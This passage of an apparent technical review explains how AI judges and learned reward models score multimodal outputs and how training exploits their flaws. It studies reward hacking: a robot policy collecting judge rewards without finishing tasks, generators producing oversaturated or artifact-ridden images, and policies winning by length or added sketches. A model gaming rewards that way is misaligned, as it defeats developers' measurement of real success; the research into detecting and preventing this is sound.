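Like the reward models that barely needed the image, a judge may pick the right response from the wording alone. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested for this by changing the judge's input. They collected 1,804 examples from 29 benchmarks and wrote questions that should be unanswerable without the image. Each judge scored a response from 1 to 10, then scored it again after one of nine changes.

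Five of the changes removed or contradicted evidence, so the score should fall. With y for the original score and ŷ for the new one, Bias-Deviation is the average of

max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

which is the share of the possible reduction that the judge actually made. If a response drops from 9 to 8, the value is 1/8, or 0.125. A drop to 1 gives the maximum of 1. The average leaves out responses that already had the lowest score.

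The other four changes shouldn't matter, so the score should stay the same. Bias-Conformity measures this as the average of

1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

A judge that never changes its score gets 1, and one that changes its score from 9 to 7 gets 0.75. Higher is better on both measures. The table shows the average over all the judges and the results for three of the strongest models with their reasoning modes switched on.

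| Change | Measure | Average | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Deviation | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Empty question | Deviation | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Black image and empty question | Deviation | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated question | Deviation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated image | Deviation | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
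| Caption added to the question | Conformity | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Unrelated image added to a text task | Conformity | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Image altered without changing its meaning | Conformity | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Question or keywords written on the image | Conformity | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Almost every judge detected when the response answered a different question, which takes only the text to check, but far fewer detected when it described a different picture. In that case GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by only 30% of the possible amount, so a response it had first scored at 9 would still get about 6.6 on average. This result matters most for training, because a policy may describe things the image doesn't show, whereas nobody blanks the image during training. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better, at 96%, so not all advanced models have this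 weakness.

Larger and specialized judges weren't reliably better. LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained to evaluate responses, scored 0.25 with an unrelated image, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.45.

Forcing the judges to give a score doesn't explain the problem. A judge with no image may have no sensible score to give, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three judges with the option to abstain. GPT-5 mini abstained on 17% of the examples, Qwen3-VL-8B on 26% and LLaVA-Critic-7B on 6.5%. On the examples they did score, their overall results were slightly worse than before.

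Stricter prompts helped a little. When the instructions made the judge inspect the question, the image and the response one by one, the average over all nine changes rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini, but barely changed for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

### Audio and video

AI judges are less accurate on audio than on images. Omni-RewardBench, a benchmark from Jin and colleagues, has 3,725 pairs of responses covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three annotators labelled which response in each pair better met a written criterion for that pair. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o matched their labels on 76% of pairs about images, 77% about videos and 71% about audio clips. The gap was wider when the responses were themselves generated media. GPT-4o scored 70% on generated images, 73% on videos and 53% on audio, which is close to chance.

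Preference training on other media seems to carry over to sound. Jin and colleagues trained an audio-capable model on preferences about text, images and video but none about audio. Its accuracy at judging generated audio rose from 55% to 66%, and its accuracy at judging responses about audio clips rose from 70% to 75%.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later ones also have trouble with video. *You Only Judge Once* includes a test of whether a judge can pick the best of four responses, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 71% of the image questions and 50% of the video questions.

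*AVENUE* (2026) compared judges with 13 people on edited videos with sound. Qwen3-Omni agreed with individual people on 67.0% of pairs, not far below the 71.1% agreement between people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results. The judge looks weaker on full rankings, where Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.35 between the judge and people but 0.55 between people. The agreement between people in this study is also a more realistic measure of human reliability than the 95.6% from Multimodal RewardBench 2.

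Videos of robots are particularly hard to judge, because the judge has to decide both whether the movements are physically possible and whether they follow the instruction. *RoboJudge* (2026) found that even the most advanced general models agreed poorly with people on such videos. The model that agreed best with people had 9 billion parameters and was trained on human labels for this task.

### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

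A judge with 75% accuracy may be a usable or a dangerous source of reward, depending on which errors it makes. Suppose a judge marks responses as right or wrong and makes a random mistake on a quarter of them. A correct response then receives an average reward of 0.75, and an incorrect one 0.25. Training is slower than with a perfect judge, but correct responses are still rewarded more, and the policy cannot learn to cause mistakes in its favor. Gao and colleagues described this harmless kind of noise for reward models.

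AI judges repeat most of their mistakes when they see the same pair of responses again, so asking them several times and taking a majority vote helps little. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 71.3% of a sample from Multimodal RewardBench 2. Hu and colleagues found that a majority vote over nine attempts raised this to 72.5%. It would have reached about 92% if the model's mistakes were independent from one attempt to the next. Voting improved GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about one percentage point and did not improve the Qwen3-VL models.

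A policy can exploit a judge's recurring mistake if the mistake follows a pattern that the policy can reproduce. In the reasoning task, for example, judges favoured responses that contained an image. When the better response had an image and the worse one was only text, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time. When the better response was the text, GPT-5 was right only 38.9% of the time, so it chose the worse response with an image in about 61% of those pairs. A policy trained on GPT-5's choices could therefore gain reward by adding sketches to bad answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference between the two cases was smaller, at 17.9 points.

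Length is even easier for a policy to change. Lee and colleagues showed five judges pairs of responses that differed in wordiness but not in meaning, and some judges strongly favoured the longer one. Judges also tended to give higher scores to their own responses, which matters when developers use a model to judge a policy that started as a copy of it.

Benchmark averages can also overstate a judge's accuracy because they include pairs of responses from different models. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of image-generation pairs from two different models but only 70.4% of pairs from the same model. For GPT-5 on sequences of text and images, the figures were 82.1% and 69.4%. All the responses in a GRPO group come from one policy, so the same-model figures are a better guide to a judge's accuracy in training.

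### A robot that earned rewards without finishing the task

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used an AI judge as the only source of reward. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, received a video of the attempt and returned 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 otherwise. Over five training runs, the reward from the judge rose while true success stayed at zero. The judge often returned 1 too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut, and the policy learned to collect those rewards.

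Early in training, false successes can outnumber real ones even when the judge's error rate is moderate. In another task, moving a can to its place, the judge recognized every completed attempt but also labeled as successes 26.1% of the clips where the task was unfinished. If the same rates applied to a model early in training that succeeded in 10 of 1,000 attempts, the judge would reward those 10 successes and about 258 failures, so 96% of the rewards would be undeserved.

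The remedy is to rewrite the judge's instruction before training starts. Gumbsch and colleagues took three demonstrations of each simulated task and cut each one into clips that all began at the start but ended at different moments, with labels for whether the task was complete. A second model saw examples of the judge's mistakes and proposed a new instruction. If the new version scored better on the clips, it replaced the old one, and the process ran for 100 steps. The score was

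true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

where the first term is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and the second is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small weight makes a false success far more costly than a missed one. It also creates a trap, because an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The researchers therefore ran ten separate searches and kept the best result.

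The improved instructions describe what the objects look like and which visible conditions count as success. For the can, false successes fell from 26.1% to zero, but the judge now recognized only 68.8% of real successes. In the example above, the beginner would receive about 7 rewards, all for real successes. Missed successes slow the policy's learning but don't teach it to do the wrong thing.

Policies trained with the new instructions did better on most tasks, with success rates up to 40% higher in one set of simulations. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-written success check. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

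The zero rate of false successes comes from the same clips that guided the search, and every failure in those clips is an unfinished part of a successful demonstration. A policy in training can fail in ways that no expert would demonstrate, such as holding an object where the camera angle makes it appear in place. The good results on the real robot suggest this rarely happened there, but Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions may stop working if the visual conditions change after the demonstrations.

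## What happens when image generators are trained on learned scores?

Most prompts given to an image generator have no correct answer to compare the picture with, so developers rely on learned scores from reward models and AI judges. This research has grown quickly, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers since mid-2025.

### From noise to a scored picture

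Most current generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted GRPO to this process. Flow-matching generators, now the dominant type, always turn the same starting noise into the same picture, but reinforcement learning requires trying alternatives and calculating how probable each one was. Liu and colleagues therefore add a little fresh noise at every step. The outcome of a step then follows a bell curve centred on the model's prediction, so its probability is easy to compute.

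In each training step, the generator makes a group of pictures from one prompt, usually between 8 and 24, and a scorer gives each finished picture a single number. GRPO then updates the denoising steps as it updates tokens in text, applying a picture's advantage to every step that produced it. If a picture with beautiful light and a six-fingered hand scores above average, the update reinforces both the light and the hand.

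The scores measure three main things. Aesthetic predictors rate visual appeal without considering the prompt. Preference models such as HPS, PickScore and ImageReward predict which picture people would choose. Other scorers measure how well the picture matches the prompt, for instance by using an object detector to check for the requested objects. All of these scorers make mistakes, and even the best AI judges choose the wrong picture in about a fifth of difficult pairs.

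### Four rewards and the flaws they all missed

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared rewards on Janus-Pro, which generates a picture as a sequence of tokens. They trained separate copies with HPS, with the object detector Grounding DINO, with both, and with ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. They planned to train each copy for about 3,000 steps.

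Training on HPS produced vivid colours at first, then oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. The HPS run began to collapse on Hong and colleagues' measures soon after step 1,200. Grounding DINO and ORM produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle, and scores for aesthetics and human preference fell. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures still looked unrealistic and oversaturated.

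Under all four rewards, the generator also produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether existing scorers penalize such flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one flawed, for the same prompt. The table shows how often each scorer scored the clean picture higher. Accuracy counts a tie as half correct.

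| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

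Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures the same score in over 70% of the pairs. A tie neither rewards nor penalises the flaw. Aesthetic Score is more dangerous, because it gave the flawed picture the higher score in 58% of the pairs.

Hong and colleagues propose a remedy called ArtifactReward, which asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". They improved the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled pictures. One resulting prompt lists signs of artifacts, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

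They then added ArtifactReward to each of the original rewards. The next table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. GPT-4o graded the pictures, and higher scores are better.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
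| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. ArtifactReward raised realism in all four cases, by 0.06 to 0.19, and usually lowered the aesthetic grade, partly because the colours became less exaggerated.

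The 1-billion-parameter version improved on all three measures under every reward, even without ArtifactReward. It started from a realism grade of only 0.36, which may be why it improved even with a flawed scorer that can apparently harm a stronger generator.

Reward hacking persists even when the reward model is built differently. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compared a reward model built on an image generator with one built on a vision-language model. With both, hacking emerged around step 1,020 of training. Faces became rigid and front-facing, and invented details accumulated.

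### Tiny score differences and full-size updates

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to how GRPO normalizes scores. Pictures made from one prompt often look alike, and reward models give them almost equal scores. Suppose four pictures score 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.306. The mean is 0.303 and the standard deviation about 0.0019, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 would give the same advantages. A difference of 0.003, which may be pure error, therefore changes the generator as much as a difference of 0.3. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage".

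FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, produced severely oversaturated pictures from about step 160 when trained with HPSv2 as the reward, even though the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward as the reward, its pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. A reward model looks at two pictures at a time and chooses the better one, and each picture's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins:

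wᵢ = (number of other pictures that picture i beats) / (G − 1)

If the four pictures above keep the same order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages become −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. GRPO normalizes the win rates too, so the update is no smaller, but the picture with the unusually high score no longer dominates it. A model that compares two similar pictures may also rank them more accurately than one that scores them separately.

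An experiment separated these two effects. It used UniGenBench, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether pictures follow the instructions in 600 prompts. FLUX.1-dev scored 61.3 before training and 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward's scores. Training on win rates computed from the same scores gave 64.3, and training on real comparisons from a pairwise reward model gave 69.5. The conversion to win rates alone removed much of the drift towards darkness. But most of the benchmark improvement came with the pairwise reward model, so normalization explains only part of the original weakness.

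The damage was hard to detect from automatic quality scores. The generator trained on HPSv2 produced oversaturated pictures and its UniGenBench score fell to 58.8, yet its PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score rose slightly, and none of these three had served as its reward.

The comparisons require more computation, but less than you would expect from their number. The time spent on rewards per training step rose from 3 to 7 seconds for groups of 8 pictures, and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of 16.

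### When the limit on updates stops working

GRPO's clipping rule is supposed to limit each update. It uses the ratio r of a denoising step's probability under the updated generator to its probability under the generator that made the picture. If the picture has a positive advantage, the rule removes the incentive to raise the step's probability further once r exceeds a limit slightly above 1, and if the advantage is negative, it removes the incentive to lower the probability further once r falls below a limit slightly below 1.

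Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that the upper limit has almost no effect in image generators. For a denoising step,

log r = −‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²Δt) − (Δμ · z) / (σ√Δt)

Here Δμ is the difference between the old and new predictions for the step, σ√Δt is the size of the added noise, and z is the random noise. The term with z averages zero, but the other term is negative whenever the prediction has changed, so the ratios tend to fall below 1 and those for successful pictures rarely reach the upper limit. In one Flow-GRPO run, the share of ratios above that limit stayed at zero at every denoising step. The limit therefore did not stop the generator from moving further towards whatever the scorer overrated.

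GRPO-Guard cancels the negative term and rescales the rest, so that both limits work and apply about equally at every denoising step. It also balances the influence of the steps, reducing the variation in update size between them from about 20-fold under Flow-GRPO to about 2.5-fold.

Wang, Liang and colleagues tested the change without a KL penalty. They measured picture quality as the average of three learned scores that weren't part of the reward, scaled so that the starting model scored 1. After 480 steps of training to render text, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 94% text accuracy with Flow-GRPO, but quality fell to 0.88. With GRPO-Guard, accuracy was 93% and quality 0.99. In a longer run on object counts, colours and positions, GRPO-Guard reduced the loss of quality but didn't prevent it, with quality falling to 0.89, compared with 0.84 for Flow-GRPO.

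When PickScore was the reward, the quality average rose to 1.16 under Flow-GRPO, even though different starting noise now produced nearly identical faces and the bodies had distorted proportions. GRPO-Guard reduced these problems, but Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct errors in the reward model itself.

Later methods have improved on GRPO-Guard. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), eight evaluators who didn't know which method made each image gave 51.4% of their preferences to the paper's method and 29.4% to GRPO-Guard. The test used only 30 prompts.

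### Retraining the scorer during the run

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-GRPO, a method meant to correct the reward model as the generator learns to exploit it. Mao and colleagues noticed that reward models often give low scores to high-quality pictures, so they use reference pictures that Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, made for the same prompts. When the generator's pictures start to score higher on average than the references, they treat this as a sign of hacking and retrain the last layers of the reward model to score the references higher. Training then continues with the corrected reward model.

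One comparison of Adv-GRPO with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3 used PickScore as the reward. The two methods reached almost the same score, 22.78 and 22.82, up from 21.70 before training. But 12 expert evaluators preferred the quality of Adv-GRPO's pictures in 70.0% of comparisons.

A rule that checks rendered text can't be retrained in this way, so Mao and colleagues combined it with a score for similarity to the reference pictures. Both methods had a text accuracy of 91%, and evaluators preferred the aesthetics of Adv-GRPO's pictures in 85.3% of comparisons.

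Some bias remained, and the generator trained on PickScore still lost some image quality compared with the untrained one. Mao and colleagues improved aesthetics, quality and match to the prompt together by replacing PickScore with DINO, a general vision model, and training a small classifier on top of it to tell reference pictures from generated ones. However, text accuracy rose only from 59% to 69%. The method also depends on good references, because the scorer will learn to reward any flaw shared by the stronger generator's pictures.

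### Counting objects and reading text

A few properties of a picture can be checked by rule. For prompts that ask for a certain number of objects, Liu and colleagues used the reward

r = 1 − |N_drawn − N_requested| / N_requested

If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the picture contains three, the reward is 0.75. For prompts that ask for a sign with certain words, a program reads the text in the picture and counts the single-character edits needed to correct it:

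r = max(1 − edits / number of characters requested, 0)

A sign that should read "OPEN" but reads "OPFN" also earns 0.75. Other rules check colours and positions. The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs come from an object detector and a text reader, which can make mistakes.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gained real skills from training on these rewards. Its score on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, rose from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy at rendering text rose from 59% to 92%. Although the model was trained on prompts with two to four objects, its accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 13% to 48%.

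Neither formula includes picture quality, though. Without a KL penalty, training on the GenEval rules lowered the DeQA quality score from 4.07 to 2.77, and training on text rendering lowered it to 3.66. In similar text-rendering runs by Wang, Liang and colleagues, the lettering took up more and more of the picture until the requested scene was lost.

With the penalty, Liu and colleagues reached almost the same accuracy while DeQA stayed above 4.0, but training took longer. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) omits the penalty from most runs because it slows training. Mao and colleagues found that the penalty lowered text accuracy from 91% to 80%, possibly because their runs were too short to offset the slower training.

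The penalty also kept the pictures varied. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without it, quality scores did not drop, but the pictures for a prompt became nearly identical. A scorer that rates one picture at a time can't detect this. DiverseGRPO, a method described by Liu, He and Li, gives a bonus to pictures unlike most of their group. It increased diversity by 13–18% without lowering quality.

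### Five million votes and a veto

Better preference data has not made training on a single score safe. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people choose between pictures from unnamed models. They then used the reward model to train FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator. The reward kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then fell.

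They then added an AI judge that answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each picture. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator's pictures to those of the original, with 50% meaning no improvement. Each figure is for the best of five checkpoints.

| Reward | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Checklist of requested content only | 36.6% |
| Preference votes only | 50.7% |
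| Both | 58.9% |
| Both, plus a check for unwanted additions | 64.2% |
| The same, plus a veto on known hacks | 63.5% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% |

Even at its best checkpoint, the generator trained only on votes was no better than the original. The check for unwanted additions applies only when the prompt leaves little creative freedom. Applying it to every prompt lowered the win rate from 64.2% to 60.5%, because the check also penalized harmless background details.

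The veto targets two hacks that Ban and colleagues found in 205 failed pictures: unrequested garbled text, and photographic realism in place of a requested drawing style. If a detector finds either hack, the veto lowers any above-average preference score to the average. Pictures without them get no bonus. When the researchers instead rewarded pictures for avoiding the hacks, the win rate was only 52.6%. The veto alone didn't improve the overall win rate, but the two generators failed on different prompts, which explains why averaging their weights helped.

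In live voting on Arena, the final version of FLUX.2-dev scored 69 rating points higher than the original. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its picture about 60% of the time. These votes are stronger evidence of improvement than a learned quality score, but the reward model was trained on votes from the same site, so the gain may be smaller with other users. A second generator, Ideogram-4, gained about 20 points, with a margin of error of 13 on the new rating.

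### Videos that stop moving

Video rewards usually combine several scores. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) uses a weighted sum of visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. With such a sum, attractive frames can make up for weak motion, and visible errors are easier to avoid in a nearly still video.

*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) reports that Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, scored lower for amount of movement after training with two earlier reward models, VideoReward and UnifiedReward-Think. In one example, a largely static fight scene became even less active. Training with a new reward model that adapts its criteria to each prompt raised the movement score from 58.6 to 70.8. The score doesn't measure whether the movement is realistic, so a generator could in principle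 raise it by adding pointless motion.

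## How do verifiable rewards work for multimodal tasks?

A question about an existing image often has a correct answer, unlike a request for a new one. A program can therefore score a response by comparing it with a reference answer, such as the number of bars in a chart, the text on a sign or the location of a dog. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes the usual reward, which is 1 if the policy's final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

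### From a response to a reward

The program first has to find the final answer in a response that may contain pages of reasoning. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two open vision-language models from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, compares two ways to do this. One is to have a language model extract the answer, which lets the policy phrase it naturally. This worked for simple questions with a single number as the answer, but it was often inaccurate once the questions covered many subjects, and very long or repetitive answers reduced its accuracy further.

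The GLM developers therefore made the policy put its final answer between two special markers, and the program reads only the text between them. Many projects use the LaTeX command for a boxed formula instead, but that is hard to parse when the answer is itself complicated code, such as an instruction to click on part of a screen. To avoid this problem, the developers added new marker tokens to the model's vocabulary.

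A response with no marked answer usually gets a reward of 0, even if the policy was reasoning correctly when it reached the length limit. To avoid this, the GLM developers insert the marker that ends the reasoning. The policy then has to give an answer, which the program can check.

Some developers also reward format. In *MM-Eureka*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for following the required format. Suppose all eight responses to a hard question are wrong, but four follow the format. Those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the policy learns the format from a question it can't answer. The GLM report recommends teaching the format before reinforcement learning begins, because frequent format errors combined with a mixed reward may destabilize training. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba specifies the format in the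 prompt for this family of open models and gives no reward for following it.

### A different check for each kind of task

The next step is to compare the answer with the reference. What counts as a match depends on the task, as the list of checks for the two GLM models shows.

| Task | How the check compares the answer with the reference |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | numbers within a tolerance; other answers by exact match or a language model |
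| Physics and chemistry | as in mathematics, but a language model compares answers with units |
| Charts | numbers within a tolerance, except years; text by exact match, then a language model |
| Text recognition | number of single-character edits between the two texts |
| Long documents | a language model compares the meaning |
| Guessing where a photo was taken | a language model compares the meaning |
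| General and spatial questions about images | exact match, then a language model |
| Locating objects | share of boxes that overlap the correct ones enough |
| Operating a screen | type of action and overlap with the correct area; questions by exact match or meaning |
| Video questions | exact match or a language model |

Most of these checks return 0 or 1. Text recognition, object location and screen tasks can also earn a fraction.

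For text recognition, the reward is

r = 1 − d(ŷ, y) / max(|ŷ|, |y|)

where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and the vertical bars stand for length in characters. Suppose an invoice number is "INV-2043" and the policy reads "INV-2048". One of eight characters is wrong, so the reward is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

GRPO compares responses only within a group, so even with partial credit, a response with one wrong digit in an invoice number gets a lower advantage than a fully correct one in the same group. This difference matters because an invoice number with a wrong digit is useless.

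Whether two answers match depends on the task. In mathematics, "43" and "43.0" are the same number, so the reward is 1. Text recognition requires copying exactly what is printed. If the label is "43", two of the four characters in the answer "43.0" are extra, and the formula gives a reward of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

Answers about charts need a tolerance because it is hard to read a bar's exact height from a picture. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) has a model choose the check for each response, and one of these checks accepts any number within 5% of the reference. If a bar's true value is 60, answers from 57 to 63 pass. The same tolerance is too loose for years, since a reference of 2020 would allow anything from 1919 to 2121, which is probably why the GLM developers exclude years from their tolerance. Counts also need an exact match, because a 5% tolerance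 on 20 objects would accept 19 and 21.

To check an object's location, the program compares the box the policy draws with the correct one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the correct box runs from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and the policy's box from (2, 0) to (12, 10). Each has an area of 100. They share a strip 8 wide and 10 high, so

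IoU = 80 / (100 + 100 − 80) = 80 / 120 ≈ 0.67

This box passes at a threshold of 0.5. The GLM reward is the fraction of boxes that pass, so a response in which two of three boxes pass would also get 0.67.

With a threshold, every passing box gets the same reward, however well it fits, so GRPO has nothing to learn from a group in which every box passes. *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the IoU over all the boxes in a response, counting boxes below the threshold as 0, so tighter fits score higher. It also rewards well-judged confidence. A box to which the policy assigns confidence c gets c if it matches an object and 1 − c if it doesn't. Both rewards are averaged over only the boxes the policy drew, so they don't penalize it for missing an object.

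### Most checks still use a language model

The GLM list of verifiable rewards covers 12 domains, counting physics and chemistry separately, and general and spatial questions separately. A language model makes at least some of the comparisons in ten of them. Only text recognition and object location rely on rules alone, although verifiable rewards are often described as purely rule-based.

Strict rules can reject correct answers. A program that compares text would mark "50 cm" wrong if the reference were "0.5 m". The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on an earlier family of text models, describes three kinds of reward that developers still combine: rules, a judge that has a reference answer, and a reward model that is trained on human preferences and has no reference answer. The judge with a reference is meant to accept correct answers that a rule would reject.

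An AI judge that compares a short answer with a reference answer should make fewer mistakes than one that works without a reference, because comparing two short answers is much easier than deciding which of two long responses is better. The judge can still be wrong, and the GLM developers found that policies learned to exploit some of their verifiers.

Some developers prefer to check answers with a language model even where rules would work. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a vision-language model with 10 billion parameters whose developers used GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model, to check answers to general visual tasks. They found it more robust than string matching to odd formatting and imperfect reference answers. It also penalizes correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. But GPT-OSS-120B takes only text as input, so it can't check whether the policy misread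 the image.

### Gains over supervised fine-tuning

The main alternative use of a reference answer is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the answer word by word. In two early studies, researchers trained the same starting model both ways on the same data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for classification and school science, mean average precision for detection, and average IoU for indirect descriptions. Mean average precision is a standard measure that accounts for both location and confidence. All scores are out of 100.

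| Task and model size | Training data | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying flowers, pets, aircraft and cars, 2 billion | 1 image per class | 56.0 | 51.7 | 80.3 |
| The same | 16 images per class | 56.0 | 64.0 | 85.3 |
| Detecting 8 kinds of object, 2 billion | 2 images per kind | 19.6 | 21.0 | 41.5 |
| The same, 7 billion | 4 images per kind | 43.0 | 44.1 | 54.3 |
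| Finding objects from indirect descriptions, 2 billion | 239 images | 26.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 |
| The same, 7 billion | 239 images | 40.4 | 39.1 | 43.9 |
| School science, 7 billion | 15,616 mathematics problems | 53.5 | 57.7 | 64.5 |

The last row comes from Meng and colleagues and the others from Liu and colleagues.

The gains were largest for the small model with very few examples. With one image per class, supervised fine-tuning made the classifier worse, while reinforcement learning raised its accuracy by 24 points. The larger model started out better and gained less.

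Part of the advantage in detection may come from the choice of reward. Liu and colleagues rewarded overlap because the test is based on overlap. Supervised fine-tuning instead treats coordinates as text, so its loss doesn't directly depend on how far a wrong box is from the right one.

In the school science comparison, the models were trained only on mathematics and tested on 500 multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects. Meng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning, particularly to subjects outside the training data. The scores for individual subjects support this less clearly than the averages do. Reinforcement learning led by 14.6 points in mathematics, 6.2 in physics, 3.8 in biology and 2.0 in chemistry, and a 2-point lead is within sampling error for 500 questions. Fine-tuning on full worked solutions averaged 57.1,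 no better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The methods were compared on the same data, but reinforcement learning used more computation because it had to generate eight responses per problem.

Meng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each mathematics problem before and after training their 32-billion-parameter model. The model improved by becoming much more reliable on problems it had originally solved at least once, while the number it never solved hardly changed. One would expect this from GRPO, which learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. The model also lost some skills. Its score on a set of geometry problems fell from 74.0 to 56.7 after the first stage of training, and recovered to 70.2 only after a second stage on about 2,000 geometry problems.

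Later results are mixed. In *GRIT*, Cho, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods with verifiable rewards on tasks that require reasoning about text-heavy images, such as financial reports. Most of the methods made the starting model worse or barely improved it. The researchers attribute this to training that reinforces correct answers even when the model misread the image. In their sample of 150 correct responses to such tasks, 35.3% contained a misreading.

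Other results suggest that the benefits can extend to tasks not used in training. In the 9-billion-parameter GLM model, training on science problems also improved its ability to locate objects, operate screens and answer general questions about images. Training on science, charts, object location and screen tasks together outperformed training on any one of them in three of five areas, but not in object location or screen operation.

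*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes joint reinforcement learning on text and images. After training on visual tasks with checked outcomes, including counting, charts and science problems, the model's scores rose from 84.7 to 86.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 84.3 to 86.4 on GPQA-Diamond, two tests that contain no images, according to notes on the report. These are before-and-after figures, so they don't show whether the same amount of extra training on text would have done as well.

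### How laboratories choose the questions

Much of the work in recent projects goes into choosing questions before training starts. For Qwen3-VL, developers had an early version of their largest model answer each multimodal question 16 times and discarded the question if every answer was wrong. Such a question may be too hard, or its reference answer may be wrong. After further tests, they had about 30,000 questions, some of them text-only. For each model they trained, they also removed questions with a pass rate above 90%.

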